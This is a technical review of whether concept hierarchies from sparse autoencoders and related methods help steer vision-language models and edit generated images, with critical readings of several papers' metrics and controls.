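Steering down the hierarchy may require the parent feature's direction as well as the child's. CFM, Wittenmayer and colleagues' SAE for CLIP patches, uses nested dictionaries, so a specific feature often encodes only what its more general parents leave out. For example, the closest text to the direction of CFM's baked potato feature is "Inspiron", the name of a line of laptops. Adding the direction of its parent feature, for potatoes, gives it a sensible name.

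To name a feature i with parents a, Wittenmayer and colleagues use the vector

v_i = b + 1.33 (w_i d_i + Σ_a s_a w_a d_a)

Here d_i and d_a are the features' directions, and w_i and w_a are their average activations on the 30 patches that activate i most. The share s_a measures how reliably the parent is active with the child, and b is the SAE's offset.

They use this vector only for naming, but the same idea could guide steering down the hierarchy. A user could set the corgi feature and its parents to their usual activations on corgi photographs, instead of activating the corgi feature alone. In the example, this gives d_dog + d_corgi in all three dictionaries. Activating only the corgi feature on a picture without a dog would give the right result under hard absorption, but only d_corgi with separate features.

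A link in a graph doesn't reveal how much of the parent to add. To confirm a link, Cao and colleagues require the directions of both features to align with the true direction d* of the child's concept:

S = min(d* · d_child, d* · d_parent)

If d* is (d_dog + d_corgi)/√2, the score is 0.71 both for separate features and for soft absorption. But the dog feature needs an activation of 1 in the first case and 0.25 in the second.

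Muchane and colleagues' H-SAE would make moving through the hierarchy simpler. Switching off only the small SAE below a parent feature would be a move up, choosing a different feature in that SAE would be a move across, and switching off the parent would remove the whole branch. This works only if the child features are more specific than their parents, which they rarely were in the H-SAE that Grandien and colleagues trained on CLIP.

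### Removing objects from captions with CFM

Wittenmayer and colleagues' captioning experiment comes closest to removing a branch. They passed CFM's reconstruction of 196 patch vectors to the language model Gemma-2 2B, which they had trained to write captions. For each object category in COCO, they took 80 images and tried to remove the object from the captions. Google's model Gemini used feature names to pick the relevant features from those active in each image, and CFM suppressed them. The baseline steered with CLIP's text embedding of the category name.

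The researchers counted only images whose original caption mentioned the object. An edit succeeded if the new caption no longer mentioned it, which they checked by text matching and with a language model. Averaged over all images, CFM's success rate was 5 percentage points higher than the baseline's, but the results varied widely between categories:

| Object | CFM | CLIP text baseline |
|---|---|---|
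| Train | 76.9% | 6.2% |
| Cat | 78.0% | 18.6% |
| Fork | 24% | 61.9% |

Gemini chose the features by name, and the paper doesn't describe using parent-child links to choose them. The links did help produce those names, so the hierarchy may have had an indirect effect. Gemini could also have chosen general and specific features together. In one example, the edit disabled several pizza-related concepts, which resembles removing a branch. But the baseline used a single direction, so the advantage over it could come from editing several features at once, with or without a hierarchy.

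The success rate doesn't show what happened to the rest of the caption. A caption that changed from "cat" to "animal" would count as a success, as would one that no longer made sense. The researchers show a picture in which they could remove the cake and keep the drink, or the reverse, but don't report how often this worked.

Following CFM's graph automatically would introduce its own errors. The researchers asked GPT-5.5 to judge 1,000 of the graph's links from example images. Both features were coherent in 727 links, and 376 of those had a clear direction, either from general to specific or from whole to part. GPT-5.5 agreed with CFM's direction for 300 of the 376 (80%). Along many of the other 76, a move "up" would make a concept more specific.

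A correct link may still be unsuitable for some kinds of steering. The descendants of "motor car" in CFM include military vehicles, which are a kind of vehicle, but also alloy wheels and their rims, which are parts. Suppressing all of these might help to remove a car completely, but moving up from "rim" to "motor car" would replace a part with a whole instead of a more general concept.

### Matryoshka SAEs on CLIP

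Zaigrajew and colleagues changed one feature at a time and did not use parent-child links either, although their SAE is called hierarchical.

In one test, they started from a photograph of an Irish police vehicle and raised the feature for Germany from 0.3 to 20, then 30. They converted the result back into a CLIP embedding and searched for the most similar images. The original photograph remained the closest match, but its distance grew as they raised the feature. The second match changed from an Irish or British police vehicle (the paper's text and figure caption differ on which) to a German one.

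This resembles a move across the hierarchy, from one country to another, that keeps "police vehicle". But the researchers describe only strengthening Germany, not removing Ireland, so this is at most half of a swap. They also show the result for only one photograph, at unusually high activations. According to the paper, very high values are rare and occur for images dominated by a single concept.

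In another test, they trained a classifier to predict gender from CLIP embeddings of CelebA portraits. Strengthening the features for beards or glasses moved its prediction towards male, and strengthening the feature for blond hair moved it towards female. The paper illustrates this with one portrait of a woman and one of a man.

These shifts are useful examples of side effects for a test of steering. Adding glasses should not change whether a picture shows a man or a woman. The experiment measures only the classifier's final prediction, so it can't determine whether the glasses direction itself contains gender information or the classifier has learned to associate glasses with gender.

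### Changing a parent in a language model

In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026) used parent-child links in their edits, but their models process only text. They learned a direction for each parent from pairs such as Paris and France. For each level of the hierarchy, they approximated the model's computation from child to parent with a separate linear map, then ran that map backwards from the parent to obtain the direction.

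To change the parent from c to c', they edited the child's last token at every layer:

h' = h + β ‖h‖ (v_c' − v_c)

For the prompt "Paris is part of", researchers subtracted the direction for France and added the one for Germany. The edit counted as a success if the model then gave Germany a higher probability than France. This edit moves across the hierarchy, from one parent (France) to another (Germany), while the prompt still names the same child (Paris).

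The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B. The second column gives the share of children whose parent the researchers could identify from the model's vectors. The last column gives results using the average vector of a parent's children instead of the learned direction.

| Hierarchy | Parent identified | Edit succeeded | Edit succeeded, averaged vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | 68% | 67% | 42% |
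| Research topics | 52% | 35% | 5% |
| People | 89% | 65% | 10% |
| Organisations | 93% | 57% | 7% |
| Organisms | 72% | 57% | 18% |

Researchers can therefore sometimes read a hierarchy from the vectors without being able to use it to steer the model. The gap was even larger in Qwen3 14B. On the examples shared by all four models in the study, the researchers identified an organism's parent 80% of the time but changed it only 12% of the time.

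The averaged vectors did poorly, although researchers often use similar averages to represent general concepts in CLIP. This poor result may not carry over to VLMs. In Savietto and colleagues' experiments, using averages to swap colours usually worked better than using probe directions.

Comparing only the two parents' probabilities also leaves out the levels above. One successful edit changed the country of Silvassa, a city in India, to Japan. A consistent edit should also change its region to Eastern Asia but keep its continent as Asia. The edit might not do both, because each level has its own directions. For example, when Sakata and colleagues identified parents level by level, they correctly placed dolphins under cetaceans but then under fish instead of mammals.

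### What a fair test should measure

To test whether a hierarchy helps VLM steering, researchers would need pictures with known contents and a hierarchy fixed in advance. They could ask the model about each relevant concept before and after a steering edit.

| Move | Should disappear | Should appear | Should stay the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corgi to dog | corgi | no other breed | dog, animal, the rest of the picture |
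| Dog to corgi | any other breed | corgi | dog, animal, the rest |
| Dog to cat | dog and its breeds | cat | animal, the rest |
| Removal of a dog | dog, its breeds, and animal if there is no other | nothing | the rest, including other animals |

A steering test should report how often the output reaches the target concept, how often ancestor concepts are preserved, how often siblings appear by mistake, and how much concepts outside the branch change. For moves across the hierarchy, researchers should also check for traits left over from the original concept, such as a corgi's short legs on a cat.

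Steering up the hierarchy, from "corgi" to "dog", is the hardest direction to score because "dog" already describes a corgi correctly before the edit. A successful edit should lower the probability of "corgi" to about what it would be for a dog of unknown breed.

Damage from steering can make a description more general, which looks like a move up the hierarchy. In Pach and colleagues' experiment, LLaVA's description changed from knives to wooden utensils, although nobody had steered it with a parent concept. When steering turns "corgi" into "dog", researchers should therefore check whether a random edit of the same size does the same.

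Comparisons between edits also need to account for their strength. In the four-dimensional example, corgi − dog has a length of 1 and corgi has a length of 2.45, so subtracting the difference might do less damage just because it is a smaller change. One solution is to give all edits the same length. Another is to tune each method until it reaches the target equally often and then compare the side effects. Li avoided the problem by removing features completely, and cites work in which interventions compared differently depending on how researchers set the strength.

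### Which controls would isolate the hierarchy?

Shuffling the tree and recomputing every vector that depends on it would show whether the correct relations matter. Researchers should use several shuffles; Nguyen and colleagues used five for CLIP's embeddings. For SAE features, the shuffled descendants should be active about as often and as strongly as the real ones. Otherwise the edit might have little effect just because the features it suppressed were already inactive.

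Zhang used a similar control for SAE directions in the language model Pythia-160m. He compared real WordNet families with 500 random groupings of siblings. The relation he predicted was stronger in the real families than in any random grouping. He also fixed his measure on one set of families before testing it on others. Researchers could likewise choose a steering layer and strength using vehicles, then test them on animals.

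A shuffled tree is too weak a baseline on its own. If it makes teapot the parent of corgi, moving up will give the wrong result. Researchers also need to compare against a flat method that uses the same concept vectors or features without the tree. For a single move from corgi to dog, the hierarchical and flat methods are identical, because both subtract corgi and add dog. A better test would hide the breed from the hierarchical method, so that it has to remove whatever breed detail is present. For removal, researchers could compare removing the descendants in CFM's graph with removing the features Gemini chooses by name, using the same number of features and the same strength.

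Finally, the result should hold for more than one SAE, because removing a feature's match in a second SAE often has a different effect. Li could predict most of these failures by comparing what the two features add at the edited layer. The predicted error is

1 + r² − 2rcρ

where c is the cosine between the features' directions, ρ is the cosine between their activations across patches, and r is the ratio of their overall strengths. With r = 1, c = 0.95 and ρ = 0.9, the error is 0.29, which is above Li's limit of 0.25. A branch contains many features, so researchers should compare the combined effect of the whole edit as well as each matched pair.

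## Does the hierarchy help to edit generated images?

People can add, remove and swap concepts in generated images by editing the vectors that guide an image generator. There is little evidence that a hierarchy from general to specific improves these edits. The most developed attempt to edit images with a hierarchy uses one that mostly links wholes to their parts, and its main test is about the order in which a picture takes shape.

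### Where the edit enters

Diffusion models start from random noise and remove some of it at each step until a picture remains. At timestep t, a network estimates the noise in the current picture x_t:

ε(x_t, t, c)

Here c is the conditioning, one or more vectors that describe the picture the user wants.

In unCLIP, c is the CLIP embedding of a photograph, and a diffusion model generates a new picture from that embedding. The user edits the embedding before the first denoising step, for example by replacing c with c + αv, and every step then uses the edited version. The diffusion model never receives the photograph, so anything the embedding doesn't record, such as the exact position of a dog's paws, can change even if α is zero.

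In a text-to-image model such as Stable Diffusion, c comes from a text encoder, which produces a vector for each token of the prompt. The edit changes these vectors before the first denoising step. A user could also change c by rewriting the prompt, so editing the vectors is worthwhile only if it does something that rewriting the prompt can't.

An edit can also be made inside the denoising network, at a chosen layer and timestep. The conditioning then still describes the original picture. Baker (2026) points out in *ESSI* that later layers and the text can bring back a concept that the edit removed.

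### Editing CLIP embeddings in 2024

A 2024 case study showed that SAE features could guide image generators that create images from CLIP embeddings. It edited embeddings using an SAE with 81,920 features, trained on 5 million CLIP image embeddings, and passed the results to Kandinsky 2.2 and Stable Cascade. Lowering the features for an animal shrank the animal until it disappeared.

A single picture activated about 60 features, and several often represented aspects of the same thing. The case study therefore clustered the active features by direction and let users change each cluster as a unit. It used the largest number of clusters for which every cluster had a minimum share of the total activation. This controls how finely the method divides a picture, but a cluster of cat features, for example, does not necessarily correspond to a parent concept in the hierarchy. The SAE also explained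 only 65% of the variance in the embeddings, and the evidence consisted of hand-picked examples.

### Which features can steer a picture?

Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025) measured this for text and images in *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*. They started with a Matryoshka SAE of 65,536 features, following Pach and colleagues' setup for LLaVA, and gave each feature two scores.

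The interpretability scores come from CLIP-Dissect, which compares a feature's activations on many images with CLIP's similarity between those images and each name on a list. The name that matches best becomes the feature's label, and the closeness of the match is the feature's score.

To measure steerability, they used Pach and colleagues' one-word test on a white image, but compared the meaning of LLaVA's answer with the feature's label. For unCLIP, they used DINOv2 embeddings to compare the generated picture with the 16 images that activate the feature most.

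| Features that score above average on | LLaVA-1.5 | unCLIP |
|---|---|---|
| both | 18.8% | 11.9% |
| interpretability only | 19.9% | 14.5% |
| steerability only | 25.0% | 42.8% |
| neither | 36.3% | 30.8% |

Kulkarni and colleagues conclude that most features are of little use for explanation or control. However, the share of features that pass both tests depends on using the average as the threshold. When they instead used the average steerability of CLIP's original neurons, the share for LLaVA rose to 29%.

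The table also shows that the two scores are almost unrelated. If they were independent, 17.0% of LLaVA features and 14.4% of unCLIP features would be above average on both. The actual share is slightly higher for LLaVA and slightly lower for unCLIP. A feature with a clear label is therefore hardly more likely than any other to produce the right picture.

Many concepts also had no feature. The SAE covered 96.3% of a list of 1,197 visual concepts, but only 72.8% and 55.4% of two larger lists related to ImageNet, even though it was trained on ImageNet.

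### Pruning features and adding named concepts

Kulkarni and colleagues built a concept bottleneck SAE (CB-SAE) to address both problems. A concept bottleneck is a layer in which each number represents a concept that someone named in advance.

They first added each feature's two scores, kept the 30,000 features with the highest sums and deleted the rest. A feature can survive this with one high score and one low score. They then listed the concepts they wanted, left out those that the remaining features already covered, and trained a small additional encoder and decoder for the others. For an activation v, the CB-SAE computes

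c = E_cb(v − b)

v̂ = D_sae z + b + D_cb TopK(c)

where z contains the activations of the remaining features and c contains one score for each added concept. Only the five highest concept scores contribute to the reconstruction. The main model had about 2,170 added concepts.

Training pursues three goals and leaves the old features unchanged:

- The reconstruction v̂ should be close to v.
- The concept scores c should match CLIP's own scores for the same names and images.
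- If v̂ passes through the concept encoder again, the resulting scores should also match CLIP's. This goal trains only the decoder and is meant to make the concepts steerable.

None of this requires LLaVA or unCLIP during training, although the earlier pruning depends on the model the user wants to steer. The table gives the results as scores between 0 and 1. In the empty-input test, only the chosen feature is active. In the white-image test, the other features keep the values they have on a white image.

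| Score | LLaVA-1.5 | LLaVA-MORE | unCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability, CLIP-Dissect | 0.154 → 0.244 | 0.194 → 0.291 | 0.058 → 0.092 |
| Interpretability, monosemanticity | 0.517 → 0.556 | 0.553 → 0.598 | 0.540 → 0.594 |
| Steerability, empty input | 0.198 → 0.261 | 0.179 → 0.192 | 0.642 → 0.659 |
| Steerability, white image | 0.203 → 0.250 | 0.177 → 0.189 | 0.654 → 0.664 |

The paper reports average gains of 32.1% in interpretability and 14.5% in steerability, but the steerability figure appears to contain an error. The paper gives a steerability gain of 14.0% for LLaVA-MORE, a variant that combines DINOv2 with the language model Gemma 2, but the scores in the table rise by only 7.3% and 6.8%. With the correct average of 7.0%, the overall steerability gain is about 12.2%. For generated images alone, the steerability gain is only 2.1%.

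### What the gains consist of

For LLaVA-1.5, the scores of the separate groups of features show where the improvement comes from.

| Features | CLIP-Dissect | Steerability, empty input | Steerability, white image |
|---|---|---|---|
| All original features | 0.154 | 0.198 | 0.203 |
| Deleted | 0.084 | 0.144 | 0.162 |
| Kept | 0.238 | 0.263 | 0.252 |
| Added concepts | 0.323 | 0.231 | 0.219 |

The kept features alone are slightly more steerable than the full CB-SAE. The rise in average steerability therefore comes from deleting weak features, and a user of the ordinary SAE could get the same benefit by ignoring them. The added concepts are easier to interpret than the kept features but less steerable. This comparison is somewhat unfair, because the added concepts are the ones the SAE had failed to learn. They still scored higher than the average original feature, so the main benefit is that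 users can steer some concepts that the original SAE lacked.

Results varied by concept. Adding the concepts "mansion" and "trees" made LLaVA answer with those words, but "heel" produced "foot", "paper clip" produced "pole" and "canine" produced "computer". In unCLIP, the original features often produced noisy pictures, and Kulkarni and colleagues found that added concepts produced higher-quality ones.

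How well a concept steers LLaVA also doesn't predict how well it steers unCLIP. Across the 1,329 concepts that the LLaVA and unCLIP versions shared, the correlation between their steerability scores was 0.06. Some disagreement is expected, because the two models use different versions and layers of CLIP and the scores measure different things. But with a correlation this low, someone who wants to edit images can't choose concepts by testing them in LLaVA.

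The unCLIP experiment measures only whether a concept appears when the input is empty or white, so it provides no evidence about unwanted changes.

### Does naming a concept fix its level of generality?

Someone who wants to turn a corgi into a generic dog could add both "corgi" and "dog" to the concept list, which would make up for a missing "dog" feature. Kulkarni and colleagues suggest that feature splitting may explain some gaps in coverage, and a supervised concept can fill such a gap directly.

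However, the list is flat, and the CB-SAE's training doesn't include the fact that every corgi is a dog. "Dog" and "corgi" may also end up in different parts of the model, because the method adds only the names that the SAE doesn't already cover. "Dog" would then be an existing SAE feature with a label from CLIP-Dissect, and "corgi" would be a new feature trained to match CLIP.

The loss for the concept scores could also make a general concept too narrow. For each concept k, it compares the CB-SAE's scores c_k with CLIP's scores y_k over a batch of images:

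L = −Σ_k cos(c_k³, y_k³)

Each image's score is cubed separately before the comparison, so an image with half the score of another counts for an eighth as much. If CLIP gives labradors much higher scores for "dog" than it gives corgis, training will make "dog" respond mostly to labradors.

The steerability score would not reveal this, because it gives "dog" partial credit for similar meaning when the label is "corgi", even though "dog" is at the wrong level. Users can name a concept to state which level they want, but the feature may not stay at that level.

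### Editing the prompt's embedding

*Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* describes edits to the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4. The researchers trained an SAE on the encoder's second-to-last layer, treating each token's vector as a separate example. To find useful features, they kept those active on nouns, adjectives and adverbs, about 10% of the total. They then generated pictures with and without each feature and had a vision-language model name the difference, which produced labels such as "desert", "elderly" and "neon".

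To add an attribute, they moved the prompt's vectors along the feature's direction. They also used classifier-free guidance, which combines two noise estimates:

ε(x_t, t, c_neg) + w [ε(x_t, t, c) − ε(x_t, t, c_neg)]

The second conditioning, c_neg, describes what the picture should avoid. Moving c towards "elderly" and c_neg away from it increases the difference between the two estimates, and a weight w above 1 amplifies that difference.

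The researchers tested 100 prompt-attribute pairs. The edited pictures had an average CLIP similarity of 0.216 to the original prompt and 0.228 to the same prompt with the attribute's name added. They take this difference of 0.012 as evidence that the edits work. But the unedited pictures had a similarity of 0.264 to the original prompt, so the edits lowered similarity to that prompt by 0.048, four times the difference.

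The researchers didn't measure how similar the unedited pictures were to the longer prompt, so some of the 0.012 might appear without any edit. They also didn't generate pictures from the longer prompt, which is what most users would try first. Stable Diffusion 3.5, which has three text encoders, was much harder to steer.

El Harzli, Wallner and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations*, did edit prompts for Stable Diffusion 3.5, using concepts they had named in advance. They wrote about 1,500 prompts from a fixed set of attributes, such as blond hair, blue eyes or holding a coffee. Each concept has ten learned numbers, which are zero in any prompt without that concept. A trained matrix W turns these numbers into an approximation of the prompt's embedding x:

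x ≈ W σ(y)

Here σ is a simple function such as one that sets negative numbers to zero. Changing brown hair to blond means deleting the ten numbers for brown and filling in those for blond. Because each concept has its own numbers, this adds the same vector to the embedding whatever else the prompt contains:

W σ(y_blond) − W σ(y_brown)

El Harzli and colleagues inspected more than 50 pictures and found that the hair colour changed correctly in all of them. Some showed combinations that weren't in the training prompts, such as a blond woman with blue eyes on horseback. But other parts of the picture sometimes changed too, and the researchers note that hair colour may be an easy case and don't claim to match the best image editors.

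This edit moves across the hierarchy, from one hair colour to another, and works without any parent concept. Writing "blond" in the prompt would give roughly the same picture as a perfect edit, because the method learns from the embeddings of written prompts. Such edits would be more useful for concepts that are hard to put into words, but the experiment included none.

### A concept graph across denoising steps

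Kong, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Black Box*, built a hierarchy inside the denoising network of Stable Diffusion 1.4. They trained separate SAEs at timesteps 899, 500 and 100. Timesteps count down as the network removes noise, so at 899 the picture is still mostly noise.

For 10,000 image captions, the researchers recorded which features were among the most active at each timestep. They then applied the PC algorithm, a standard causal discovery method, which removes the link between two features if they are statistically independent once other features are taken into account. In one of the graphs this produced, a feature at timestep 899 covers a cat's whole face, one at 500 covers the centre of the face, and two at 100 cover the eyes and the mouth.

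Kong and colleagues' theory treats a whole as the result of its parts, so a bicycle depends on wheels, a frame and handlebars in the right arrangement. They prove that the true concepts can be recovered, up to their order and a rescaling of each, if the links between parts and wholes are sparse enough. For every part, there must be some set of wholes that have only that part in common. For example, a car and a bicycle could identify "wheel" if they shared nothing else. If knights and horses always appeared together, a model would learn them as one concept. The proof also needs assumptions about how pictures arise that nobody can check directly, as they acknowledge.

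To test whether early features are more global, they generated images from 10,000 prompts, switched off the most active feature at one timestep, and compared the results with the originals.

| Timestep | Area covered by the strongest feature | Perceptual change (LPIPS) | CLIP similarity to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 899 | 53% | 0.220 | 0.948 |
| 500 | 30% | 0.020 | 0.995 |
| 100 | 27% | 0.002 | 0.999 |

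Switching off a feature at timestep 899 changes the picture far more than switching it off at timestep 100. Almost all the denoising is still to come at timestep 899, so any disturbance has more steps in which to grow. A random change of the same size might produce the same pattern, and the test didn't include one as a control. The test is good evidence that broad layout forms before fine detail, but it would give the same result if the links in the graph were wrong.

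This order in time also differs from an is-a hierarchy. An eye is part of a face, not a kind of face, and one of the paper's captions calls the relation part-whole. The two orders can conflict. A corgi's short legs affect the animal's outline, so they should appear early, even though "corgi" is more specific than "dog". A tabby's stripes are fine detail, so they should appear late. No timestep corresponds to the level of generality of "animal" or "dog".

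### Comparison with changing the prompt

Kong and colleagues compared their edits with ordinary prompting on three tasks. Adding a tabby pattern to a cat resembles a move down the hierarchy, since a tabby is a kind of cat. Replacing a rock with a tree stump is an exchange. Each table cell gives the edited image's similarity to the original picture, then its similarity to the text describing the edit.

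| Task | Prompt only | SAE without hierarchy | SAE with hierarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add tabby pattern | 0.91 / 0.27 | 0.83 / 0.28 | 0.93 / 0.28 |
| Add mountains | 0.84 / 0.33 | 0.83 / 0.32 | 0.91 / 0.33 |
| Replace rock with stump | 0.93 / 0.31 | 0.95 / 0.29 | 0.96 / 0.31 |

The hierarchical method fits the new text about as well as prompting does and preserves more of the original. This reading takes higher similarity to the original as better, as the caption of the paper's table does. An arrow in the table marks lower similarity as better, but the caption's version makes more sense for an edit. The method's advantage in similarity to the original is largest for mountains, at 0.07. It is 0.03 for the stump, or one and a half standard deviations, and 0.02 for the tabby pattern, which is less than one standard deviation.

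We can't tell from these numbers whether the links between concepts help. The hierarchical method edits each feature only at its own timestep, and that timing alone can prevent the distortions that come from editing at every step. Testing a version with the same timing but shuffled links would separate the effect of the links from the effect of the timing. The edited pictures might also stay close to the originals because the edits change too little. We can't rule this out, since the paper doesn't report how well the unedited pictures already matched the new text.

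The evidence is stronger for removing a concept that a prompt is meant to produce. Kong and colleagues suppressed nudity on four sets of prompts and compared their method with a negative prompt, which names what to leave out of the image. The table gives the nudity detection rate in per cent, so lower is better.

| Prompts | No edit | Negative prompt | Feature edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| I2P | 17.8 | 0.74 | 0.25 |
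| Ring-A-Bell, average | 88.1 | 31.7 | 1.05 |
| P4D | 98.7 | 10.0 | 0.66 |
| UnlearnDiffAtk | 69.7 | 1.46 | 2.11 |

The feature edit did much better on two sets and slightly worse on one. On ordinary prompts, it left the average match between picture and text unchanged at 31.3, while the negative prompt lowered it to 30.1. The paper claims the best results on every benchmark, although other methods in its table have lower rates on Ring-A-Bell and UnlearnDiffAtk. Editing vectors can thus be more reliable than changing words when a prompt is designed to bring out the unwanted concept. But the task is to suppress one concept, which doesn't require knowing its parents or children.

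Baker uses a stricter test of side effects. He tests the same features for both removing and inserting a concept, and notes that earlier papers on finding a named concept's features in diffusion models reported results for only one of the two. His 1,000 prompts combine 20 objects with 50 artistic styles. To test the removal of horses, he regenerates all 1,000 pictures from the same random noise, so the comparison also shows whether the edit changes pictures of other objects, such as birds. Baker reports that his method does well at both removal and insertion, but his 20 objects form a flat list, with no broader concepts above them or narrower ones below.
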